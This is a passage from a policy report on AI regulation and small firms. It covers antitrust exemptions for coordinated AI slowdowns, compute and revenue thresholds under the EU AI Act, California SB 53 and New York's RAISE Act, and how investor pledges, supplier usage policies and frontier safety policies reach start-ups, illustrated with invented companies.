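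The bill would not require large firms to include small ones in their agreements or consult them. The notices to the Department of Justice would be exempt from public disclosure, so a small developer might never learn that its largest competitors had agreed on a delay.

The wording on boycotts also has a gap. The bill says its protection for sharing information doesn't permit boycotts or price-fixing, but that sentence doesn't mention the protection for delays. The delay provision covers limits on the "use" or "deployment" of AI without specifying whose AI. A group could try to argue that the provision protects an agreement to keep an outsider's model off the market, although the group would still have to prove that safety was its exclusive purpose. Applying the same limit to the delay provision would close the gap.

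### The fear of a cartel

The main objection to an exemption from competition law is that it could protect a cartel of large firms. If the leading developers may lawfully agree to slow down, each can spend less on training the next model while customers keep paying for the current one.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, raised a related concern in September 2026, the week after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and an antitrust exemption. Speaking personally and without naming Anthropic, Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) describes his remarks as the first public sign of the Trump administration's view. His concern is a version of the argument about raising rivals' costs, but it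 depends on regulation also holding back small firms, which could otherwise gain from a pause among the leaders.

Others doubt that the companies need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues more mildly that existing law leaves several routes for joint safety work.

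Most of the unnamed antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. *Allied Tube* supports that warning, since opponents of plastic conduit also argued that it was dangerous in a fire.

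Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states, as Just Security points out, so it wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. The authorities issued guidance in 2014 that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cybersecurity threats, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption the next year. That exemption covers information and assistance, which are much less risky for customers than an agreed delay. Congress could pass a similar exemption for AI and leave delays to a law that applies to everyone.

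### Where the proposals stand

No exemption for AI safety seems to be in force yet. Schiff and Banks's bill had received no recorded vote by late August 2026, according to PolicyRisk (2026). AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists nine co-sponsors for the House version, five of them Republicans. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

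Senators also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but it is unclear whether the final law will include it.

The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

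Official guidance may be more likely. From 23 February to 24 April 2026, the Department of Justice and the FTC took comments on new guidelines for cooperation between competitors, according to one submission (Abbott, 2026). The agencies had published nothing on AI by early August, and the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November. New guidelines could restore the 20% safety zone, which would let small developers work together without first paying for a legal opinion.

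## Who must comply: obligations and exemptions that depend on size

A small firm that had no part in writing a rule may still escape it, because many AI rules apply only to companies or models above a certain size. Lawmakers mainly use four methods to fit a rule to the firm:

- a threshold of computing power, so that the rule covers only models that took more than a set number of operations to train;
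- a threshold of revenue;
- lighter duties for small firms, such as shorter forms;
- practical help, such as templates, lower fees and priority in "regulatory sandboxes", where a firm tests a product under an authority's supervision before selling it.

California and New York combine the first two. The EU uses the first for AI models, and the last two mainly for products.

### The EU's computing threshold

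Under the AI Act, nearly every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, and all must have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though a provider can argue that its model is an exception.

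The provider's size makes no difference to this presumption. A small team can cross the line if it has the money, and the sum is smaller than it sounds. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. It does 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of C operations costs

$2 × C / (1.44 × 10^18).

That is about $14 million for 10^25 operations and $139 million for 10^26, before salaries, data and failed runs. If chips later perform four times as many operations for the same price, 10^25 operations will cost $3.5 million. A fixed threshold will therefore cover ever smaller firms even if the law doesn't change. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations.

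The threshold is only the default. The regulator can also consider a model's training data, test results and number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models below the threshold, according to an expert report quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the presumption at 10^25 and kept the Commission's power to change it.

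Likewise, the safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose models applies only to models with systemic risk. For the other duties, the European Commission offers a standard form for documenting a model, so a small developer doesn't have to design its own. The safety chapter also allows simplified compliance for smaller firms, which may be excused from some reporting. It doesn't specify which reports they can skip, so a small developer would probably have to ask the AI Office.

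The July regulation also ended the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the Union. The Commission now only assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. This removes one way to pressure large companies that refuse to sign, but it also means small developers no longer face an officially imposed text they had no chance to debate.

### Lighter duties for small and mid-sized firms

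Most of the EU's relief for small firms applies to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The July regulation extended much of this relief to "small mid-caps", which are too large to be SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff. According to the Council of the EU, these firms must also have a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
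|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management in proportion to size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified version of some parts of quality management | Yes, if independent of other firms | No |
| Priority in a sandbox run by the AI Office | Yes | Yes |
| Lower maximum fines | Yes | Yes, except for banned uses of AI |

Extending the relief makes sense if European firms resemble the American ones that Trebbi and Zhang studied, whose compliance costs as a share of wages peaked at around 500 employees. In that case, the old limit of 250 employees would have excluded firms whose burden was near its highest.

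The relief in the third row used to apply only to firms with fewer than ten staff. Firms must also be independent to qualify, which could exclude some start-ups. A firm can lose the relief if a large company owns a quarter of it, though the EU's definition makes exceptions for venture capital funds. The Commission must write guidelines on what firms may simplify, and the regulation requires the level of protection to stay the same.

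Smaller firms also face lower maximum fines. For most breaches, the maximum for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME or small mid-cap, it is the lower of the two. A firm with a turnover of €4 million would pay at most €120,000, and a small mid-cap with €150 million would pay at most €4.5 million.

Fines for breaking the duties on general-purpose models come under a separate article, and this relief doesn't cover them. A young laboratory with no sales could in theory be fined €15 million, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

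The most valuable relief may be a delay that every company gets. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. According to the regulation, the delay is partly due to late technical standards. Tarn, the invented thirty-person company, gains more from the delay than a company with a large legal department, which could have managed without the standards.

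Sandboxes may come too late to help much. Member states have until August 2027 to open theirs, so a firm that makes hiring software could have only four months to use one before its duties start. The AI Office can open its own but doesn't have to.

### Revenue thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 has two tiers. "Frontier developers" are above its computing threshold of 10^26 operations. "Large frontier developers" also had revenue above $500 million the year before, including their affiliates' revenue.

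*California SB 53* (2025) places few duties on smaller frontier developers. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. An expert could write this report in a day or two. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

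The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will apply the same two tests from 1 January 2027 and give developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement at least every two years and share the cost of the state office that oversees them. In both states, only large developers can be fined for breaking these duties.

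Legislators narrowed both laws to larger companies before settling on a revenue threshold of $500 million. California's bill had a threshold of $100 million in revenue until September 2025. New York's original Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

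The federal government could still override both laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would allow the federal government to block state AI laws for three years, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

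Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that overriding state laws will require support from both parties.

### Three companies under the same rules

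Three more invented companies show how far the thresholds can disagree.

- **Orrin** is a giant with 100,000 staff and $200 billion in revenue. It trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations.
- **Calder** is a laboratory with 60 people, $1 billion from investors and no sales. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $278 million at the prices above.
- **Pell** is a start-up with 12 people and $1 million in revenue. It takes an open model that someone else trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and adapts it to sort job applications, using another 10^22 operations. This costs about $14,000.

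All three release their models in both Europe and the United States.

| Rule | Orrin | Calder | Pell |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | For any it sells | For any it sells | Yes |
| EU relief for SMEs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Basic report and incident reports in California and New York | Yes | Yes | No |
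| Safety framework in California and New York | Yes | No | No |
| Fines under the two state laws | Yes | No | No |

Calder is the hard case. In Europe it has the same safety duties for its model as Orrin, even though it also counts as an SME. In the United States it has hardly any duties. It would have been a large developer under New York's original test because it spent more than $100 million on computing, but it isn't one under the revenue test. Even if Calder earns $2 billion in 2027, it won't count as large until January 2028.

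Calder's investors could change the result. Orrin's revenue would count if Orrin bought control of Calder, but not if it bought a tenth of the shares without gaining control, even if that money paid for the whole training run.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For Pell, that would be about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, or $23 million. California defines a frontier developer by how much computing power "the person has used", which also seems to leave Pell out. But hiring software is a high-risk use in the EU, so Pell will have to manage risks, keep records and prepare technical documentation. Pell, the smallest of the three companies, therefore has more EU duties for its one product than Calder would have for a simple chatbot.

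Thresholds based on training compute and revenue are popular because a company can easily work out both figures, though neither measures danger directly. Calder knows before training starts how many operations it plans to use, and any company knows last year's revenue. Outsiders can't easily check either figure for a private company.

### What compliance costs a small firm

The best-known estimates of the AI Act's compliance costs come from 2021, when it was still a proposal. The Commission paid for a study led by the think tank CEPS. The study listed the tasks the law would require and multiplied the hours they would take by a standard wage. It estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a firm with €4 million in annual revenue, roughly Tarn's size, the setup cost is 5% to 8% of that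 revenue.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, used these figures to warn that a high-risk AI system could cost a firm with €10 million in turnover up to €400,000. CEPS researchers objected that this assumed the firm had no quality management system. Many companies that sell medical or industrial products already have one and would only have to extend it.

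Both sides are partly right. Tarn sells to hospitals, so it may already have most of a quality management system. Pell, which sells hiring software, probably has none of it. The cost per product also falls if a firm sells several, because it can reuse the same system for each one. But these forecasts were based on a draft law, and the simplified route of 2026 should reduce the cost for SMEs. The forecasts show reasonably well which tasks are expensive, but they are a poor guide to what a firm will pay in 2028.

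### The "Little Tech" argument

Some investors think rules like these protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz popularised the term "Little Tech" with their 2024 manifesto, *The Little Tech Agenda*. They argue that incumbents use regulation to keep start-ups out. Their firm wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI but not to regulate how models are developed.

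An exemption doesn't fully answer them. Investors back a start-up because they expect it to grow, so they also care about the rules that apply above the threshold. The firm has also backed start-ups that are not small, including Mistral AI and Safe Superintelligence, so it has a direct interest in how the law treats companies like Calder.

Trade groups have made a narrower complaint. ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) describes members' concerns that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were disproportionate for small companies, and welcomes the July changes for addressing several of them. ACT speaks for small app developers, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding. Even so, Pell's position suggests that the complaint is largely right.

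The opposing view is that risk depends on what a model can do, regardless of its developer's size. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 53's predecessor in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. The experts he then appointed cautioned against thresholds based on the developer, which they thought could miss small firms with powerful models and catch huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

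California's combined test deals with the second problem, because a bank with $50 billion in revenue isn't a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The first problem remains, as Calder shows.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and defended its exemption for smaller companies, which it said "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This is not what the Little Tech argument predicts, since a large company that wanted to burden its small rivals would be unlikely to defend that exemption. But Anthropic gave up little by doing so, because few firms below $500 million could threaten it.

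The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, took the other side. Their letter said the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". The groups may have wanted to raise smaller rivals' costs, although they also asked for milder penalties and more time to correct mistakes, which would help every developer the bill covered. They may also have meant what they wrote, or hoped that a wider bill would draw more opposition.

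Their example was DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models surprised the industry in early 2025. It doesn't support their case as well as it seems to. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, times the number of tokens in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3 model, that gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

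This is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Removing the revenue test would have made no difference, because the model would still have fallen below the computing threshold.

Covering such models would take a capability test, which is harder to run. Every small firm, including those with harmless models, would have to pay for some testing to find out whether it was exempt. SB 53 also directs the state to prefer definitions that a company can apply before it starts training, when there is no model to test. A cheap first screening, with full testing only for models that do well on it, might be a fair compromise.

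Size thresholds also work poorly for adapted models. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than training it, so a company like Pell could make a safe open model dangerous for a few thousand dollars. Any threshold based on money or computing power that was low enough to cover such a company would also cover thousands of harmless start-ups. The trade groups asked California to make clear that the original developer isn't responsible for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially changed. If California agreed, there might be no one with duties under SB 53 for the changed version.

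The Little Tech argument is therefore weak against the two state laws, which require almost nothing of firms with less than $500 million in revenue. It is stronger against the EU's rules for high-risk systems, at least until the simplified forms and guidelines exist. The argument from capability is strongest for laboratories like Calder. The EU's approach suits them better, because a company that can spend $278 million on training can afford to test the resulting model.

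The EU has also shifted some of the work to suppliers. Under the July regulation, companies that supply models for high-risk systems can be fined if they don't agree in writing to give the buyer the information and technical access it needs to comply. For a firm like Pell, this may help more than a shorter form, because Pell can't document how someone else trained the model. The rule also applies to general-purpose models with an open licence, though it's hard to see how a twelve-person firm would get a written agreement from a developer whose model it downloaded.

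### Exempt firms and the writing of the rule

A firm below the threshold has less reason to help write the rule. Suppose a badly designed duty would cost Calder $3 million if it ever applied, and a seat on the group that drafts it costs $160,000. Let p be the chance that Calder will cross the threshold, and q the chance that its engineer gets the duty changed. The seat is worth paying for if

p × q × $3,000,000 > $160,000.

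If q is 10%, Calder should take part only if it thinks p, its chance of crossing the threshold, is more than 53%. Orrin is already above the threshold, so its p is 1 and the seat is clearly worth the money. Calder's founders may well expect to succeed, but they have more urgent work, and the benefit is years away.

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it uses "industry-consensus best practices". Other companies will have settled what that means by the time Calder crosses the size threshold. The six-member Frontier Model Forum is already writing down what it considers the consensus. Calder could end up adopting those practices in its first year as a large developer without having discussed any of them.

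Exempt firms sometimes take part in debates over legislation. The supporters of SB 53 included a few small technology companies, such as Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. The registered opponents were all trade or business associations. This is weak evidence of small firms' involvement, because signing a letter of support takes much less time than helping to draft a bill, and the list of supporters and opponents doesn't show what happened in private meetings.

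Whether exempt firms are invited to take part varies. The EU's Signatory Taskforce admits only companies that have signed the code. The July regulation requires the Commission to pay particular attention to the needs of SMEs and small mid-caps when it writes guidelines on the AI Act, but doesn't give those firms a role in writing them. In New York, the Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Only the large developers pay for the office and file statements with it, so its staff will probably know them best.

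California has a more open procedure. Each year its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the thresholds, taking into account input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Part of the department's task is to make sure that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" developers. Calder has $1 billion in the bank, so it is well-resourced, but the present definition depends on revenue. If the Legislature later replaced revenue with capital or spending on computing, Calder could count as a large developer even with no sales.

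## How early-stage companies are reached: investors, suppliers and published policies

Norms reach most young AI companies through someone they depend on, such as an investor who wants to see a testing plan or a supplier whose contract forbids certain uses. These companies may also copy a larger company's published policy. Most never vote on norms in a committee or comment on a draft.

Sedge is a hypothetical company of ten people with $1 million in annual revenue. It sells software to doctors' surgeries. The software drafts replies to patients' questions using a language model that another company runs. Sedge has no lawyer and belongs to no industry body.

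### What start-ups already do

*Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) surveyed AI start-ups and found that 58% had a set of AI principles. A later presentation put the figure at 59%. *AI Startups and Ethics* (Impink, 2024) reports that the researchers contacted 4,593 firms, mainly in Europe and the United States, and received 376 responses from founders and other senior staff.

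Only 8% of the firms responded, so the true figure could be much lower. Founders who care about ethics are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. If only 20% of the firms that didn't reply had principles, about 23% of all the firms would have them.

Having principles is also an easy test to pass, because Sedge could write a page of them in an afternoon. But *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) reports that some start-ups took costly steps to follow theirs, such as dropping training data and turning down business.

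*Ethical AI development* also reports that the surveyed start-ups were more likely to have principles if they had shared data with large technology firms, had to deal with privacy rules, or had raised money beyond a seed round. This fits the idea that norms reach start-ups through business partners, the law and investors. It doesn't prove it, because start-ups with large partners and later funding probably also have more people to write principles.

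There is less evidence on what stops start-ups from doing more. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that awareness had grown and more companies used toolkits and guidelines. But staff still had limited training and uneven support from their employers, and the tools often didn't fit their product or way of working.

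The review covers companies in general, and many of the problems it describes apply only to organisations large enough to have departments. At Sedge, the more likely problem is that responsible AI is nobody's job. Fewer studies focus on small firms, but *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines how AI start-ups comply with outside pressure and resist it. No one seems to have surveyed start-ups on whether they have heard of particular shared norms, such as the Seoul commitments.

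### Investors: the Responsible Innovation Labs pledge

The main attempt to spread norms through investors came from Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a non-profit coalition of investors and technology executives. Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture capital firm General Catalyst, co-founded it. In November 2023, RIL launched a set of voluntary commitments for start-ups and their investors at an event in San Francisco with the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Axios reported that 35 investors had signed, including General Catalyst, Lux Capital and Mayfield.

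A slide that RIL showed two weeks later, in Silicon Catalyst's *Welcome to our AI Wonderland* (2023), lists the five commitments. In slightly expanded form, they are:

- to commit to responsible AI, with internal processes for managing it;
- to earn trust by being appropriately open about the company's AI;
- to forecast its risks and benefits;
- to audit and test products for safety;
- to keep making improvements.

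A 15-page guide explained how to carry them out. It suggested ways to run safety tests, consult outsiders and set up a responsible AI team, which at Sedge might be one founder spending Friday afternoons on the work.

RIL deliberately targeted start-ups. A person close to the effort told Fortune that the organisers didn't want AI rules written in favour of the biggest companies (Confino, 2023, *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use for startups*). Lauren Wagner, an adviser to RIL, pointed out that large companies have staff with PhDs for this work and early-stage companies don't. Raimondo also said that commitments from only the biggest AI companies were not enough, according to Government Technology.

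Funds that signed took on very few obligations. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) describes a draft that asked funds to consider the commitments during due diligence, the checks an investor makes before investing, and to encourage companies they had already backed to follow them. It also notes that venture capital firms rarely control a company alone, although several together may own most of it.

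RIL had no way to enforce any of this. Its director, Gaurab Bansal, hoped that founders would watch whether the funds kept their word and that the funds would watch the founders, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups*. But a founder who will need more money from the same fund the next year would find it hard to hold that fund to its word.

### Who wrote the investors' pledge

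Start-ups had more say in this text than in the White House or Seoul commitments. Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview* names a core working group of twenty people who met weekly through the summer of 2023. Five were founders or chief scientists of young AI companies (Arthur, Credo AI, Hippocratic AI, Hive and MosaicML), and several others were investors. RIL also gave an address for anyone who wanted to contribute.

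The group also included members from Meta, Salesforce and Anthropic, and OpenAI contributed to the draft. So some of the best-resourced developers took part in developing even a norm for start-ups, though in this case they were a minority. RIL also consulted academics, civil society groups and the Commerce Department, which gave feedback on its own priorities.

The five start-ups weren't typical. Arthur and Credo AI sell software for monitoring or governing AI, so a norm of monitoring and governing AI could bring them customers. The five could also spare someone every week for a summer. If each meeting took three hours with preparation, twelve meetings would cost Sedge $4,320 at the $120 an hour used in earlier examples. That is far cheaper than having an expert spend half their time on a standards committee, but a company without customers yet might still decline.

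### The reaction

Marc Andreessen, whose firm later published *The Little Tech Agenda*, reposted the announcement with the words "Absolutely not". Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab* reports that other people online mocked the signatories, and that some joked founders now had a list of investors to avoid. It describes the firms as respectable but criticizes the vague definitions and the approach to testing.

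Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) attributes the dispute to a wider split among venture capitalists over whether AI needs its own rules. It adds that both sides are advertising to founders, whose companies they want to fund.

A weakness of investors' norms is that they put the most pressure on start-ups with the fewest funding offers, which aren't necessarily the ones with the riskiest products. Founders with several offers can choose a fund that doesn't ask about testing, but founders with only one have to answer whatever that fund asks.

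### What investors did afterwards

The list of signatories soon grew to more than 100 venture funds and other technology organisations, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In advice to clients, the firm said it expected the funds to ask start-ups for risk forecasts, detailed testing plans, evidence of internal oversight, and red teaming, but it did not report that any funds had done so.

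There is at least one clear case of later use. Radical Ventures, a signatory that invests only in AI, published the framework it uses to assess start-ups. Morris and Rosenberg explain in *Underwriting Responsible AI* that investors score each threat by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Suppose a fund scores both from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A wrong dose in one of Sedge's replies might get 2 for likelihood and 5 for harm, or 10 out of 25, while a rude reply might get 3 and 1, for a total of 3.

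Radical wants the scores used to guide a discussion, not as a checklist. The discussion can help the start-up, because the fund may invest extra money to pay for safety work. If Sedge needed $50,000 for proper testing, asking during this discussion would be much easier than asking a year later.

Nobody seems to have evaluated whether the signatories kept the pledge. Responsible Innovation Labs' later list of guides and articles includes an elections playbook for start-ups but no report on what funds did. Checking would have been expensive. The MacArthur Foundation's *Responsible Innovation Labs* records a grant of $400,000 over two years, which wouldn't pay for one full-time expert at $240,000 a year for those two years.

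Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty to protect human rights* (December 2023) concluded that most of the twelve investors it surveyed were ignoring their responsibility to check investments for harm to human rights. The survey covered the ten largest venture funds that had invested in generative AI and two large start-up accelerators, Techstars and Y Combinator. Two of the funds, General Catalyst and Insight Partners, are signatories of the pledge, but the survey came too early to test it.

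Reframe Venture and two partner organisations ran a newer survey of 56 venture capitalists from September 2025 to February 2026. According to Fehlinger (2026), in *Pioneering VC Survey*, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But only 14%, about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, and 27% thought they had enough expertise. Fewer than half included responsible AI in due diligence (UK Private Capital, 2026).

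Even these results may well overstate the share of venture capitalists who ask about AI risks. The organisers sent the survey to their own networks, whose members have already shown an interest in responsible investing.

Venture firms may be coming under more pressure from their own investors. Pension funds and other institutions supply much of the money that venture firms invest, and about half of the venture firms surveyed expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised a fund. A pension fund could then ask a venture firm about AI risk, and the venture firm could ask Sedge. The wording of those questions would have passed through two organisations without any input from Sedge.

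Investors could also make firmer demands than RIL did. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* calls on investors to consider its principles when they invest and then "insist on" monitoring, whereas RIL's draft only had them encourage it. The principles are voluntary for investors, but a start-up might find them hard to refuse once it had taken the money.

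### Suppliers: rules that come with the model

A company that sells access to a model usually attaches a usage policy, which lists prohibited uses and the precautions customers must take. In 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs jointly recommended that developers publish and enforce such rules. Their recommendations could therefore become contract terms for thousands of firms that had never heard of them.

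Suppose Sedge's supplier has a clause requiring a qualified person to review medical advice before a patient receives it. The supplier's lawyers write the clause, perhaps after talking to other developers about good practice. Sedge must then change its software so that no advice goes out unchecked, and explain the delay to the surgeries. If Sedge buys access through a cloud company, it may have to accept that company's terms as well.

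If Sedge sends 50,000 replies a year and a nurse needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checks take about 417 hours. At $60 an hour, they cost $25,000, or 2.5% of Sedge's revenue. The rule may well be worth it, because a nurse would notice a dangerous dose. But each reply adds 50 cents, and this is the kind of variable cost that matters in Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs. A supplier that sold its own product to surgeries and exempted itself from the clause would gain an advantage over Sedge.

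A supplier has a much stronger sanction than an investor or the White House because it can cut off a customer's access, and without the model Sedge has no product. It may also notice violations more easily than an outsider, since every request passes through its servers, although it probably can't see whether a nurse read the reply.

Sedge's main protection is that it can change suppliers. If moving to another model takes 300 hours of engineering, it costs $36,000, so leaving to avoid a clause that costs $25,000 a year would pay for itself in about 17 months. But if all the suppliers adopt the same clause, as they might after agreeing on a shared norm, Sedge can't avoid it by switching. Customers therefore lose bargaining power as large developers get better at agreeing with one another.

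This is also the best safety argument for a shared clause. A start-up that wanted to skip the nurse's check couldn't do so by choosing the least careful supplier. Careful start-ups would benefit too, because rivals could no longer undercut them by leaving out the check.

Evidence on how usage policies affect start-ups is indirect. In the data Impink presented, 48% of start-ups shared data with another company, and 15% did so with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The link between sharing data and having AI principles fits the idea that large partners pass on their norms. However, the survey measured data-sharing relationships, and a start-up could buy access to a model without sharing data.

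Large customers can have the same effect. An ImpactAlpha article by Oliver Nixon, Reframe Venture's research lead, describes big companies making responsible AI a condition of purchase. A hospital group, for example, might send Sedge a 150-item questionnaire. Sedge could lose the sale by leaving it blank, but it can at least talk to the person who sent it.

Suppliers also present their rules as help. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* calls governance "a shared responsibility across the AI value chain" and promises to make good practice more accessible. Sharing responsibility is reasonable, because Microsoft can't see how a surgery uses Sedge's software and Sedge can't see how a model was trained. But the supplier normally drafts the contract that divides the responsibility.

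### Copying a published policy

Sedge could also adapt a policy from a larger company's website. The most influential texts of this kind are frontier safety policies, in which a developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

The research organisation METR introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had detailed policies by the time sixteen companies promised at Seoul to write one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The other companies therefore had three examples to copy, all from well-resourced developers.

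The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies, which come from the six members of the Frontier Model Forum and from xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. The next table shows how many policies contain each of the nine elements METR looked for, and which elements four developers outside the Forum adopted. Magic is a start-up that builds coding models, but G42 and the South Korean internet company Naver aren't small firms.

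| Element | Policies with it (of 12) | G42 | Magic | Naver | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight, inside or outside the company | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A plan to update the policy | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capability levels that call for new safeguards | 9 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
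| A schedule for tests | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Yes | No | No | No |

On average, the Forum's members have adopted 8.8 of the nine elements, and the other six developers have adopted 6. The elements that everyone adopted are fairly easy to promise. The less common ones can require a company to stop work or to spend heavily on finding out what its model can do.

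G42's policy has all nine elements, so a developer outside the Forum can match the full structure. Cohere's has only four, but METR notes that it emphasises risks in particular fields, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, instead of focusing only on catastrophes. That may suit a company whose models are well behind the frontier. Magic and xAI rely more than most on numerical benchmarks, which are probably easier for a small team to run than long studies with experts. Counting elements measures how closely a policy resembles the early ones, so a developer with a good reason to do something different will score badly.

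METR's list also helps to show who kept the Seoul promise. Twenty companies had made the promise by December 2025, and twelve of them had published a policy. Of the first sixteen to sign up, IBM, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Inflection, Mistral AI and Zhipu are not on the list. Three of the four smaller model developers are missing, compared with two of the seven large technology companies.

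This suggests that smaller developers found the promise harder to keep, but the numbers are tiny and METR's list may leave out relevant documents. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an IBM safety and governance framework that isn't on the list. METR also helped invent this type of policy, so it may be quicker to recognise documents that follow the original form.

Copying another company's published policy can prepare a company for later laws. METR places passages from the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 alongside the companies' own texts, and both call for developers to define levels of capability or risk. Ideas that one company tried in 2023 were in a state law two years later. A small developer that copied them early would have less to change, even though it had no part in choosing them.

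Most of a frontier policy would be useless to Sedge. It can't protect weights it doesn't hold, or halt the development of another company's model. It could sensibly adopt four of the nine elements: safeguards, oversight, a schedule for tests and a plan for updates. If it copied the other five to impress a hospital, it would be making promises it couldn't keep.

### Free tools and paid help

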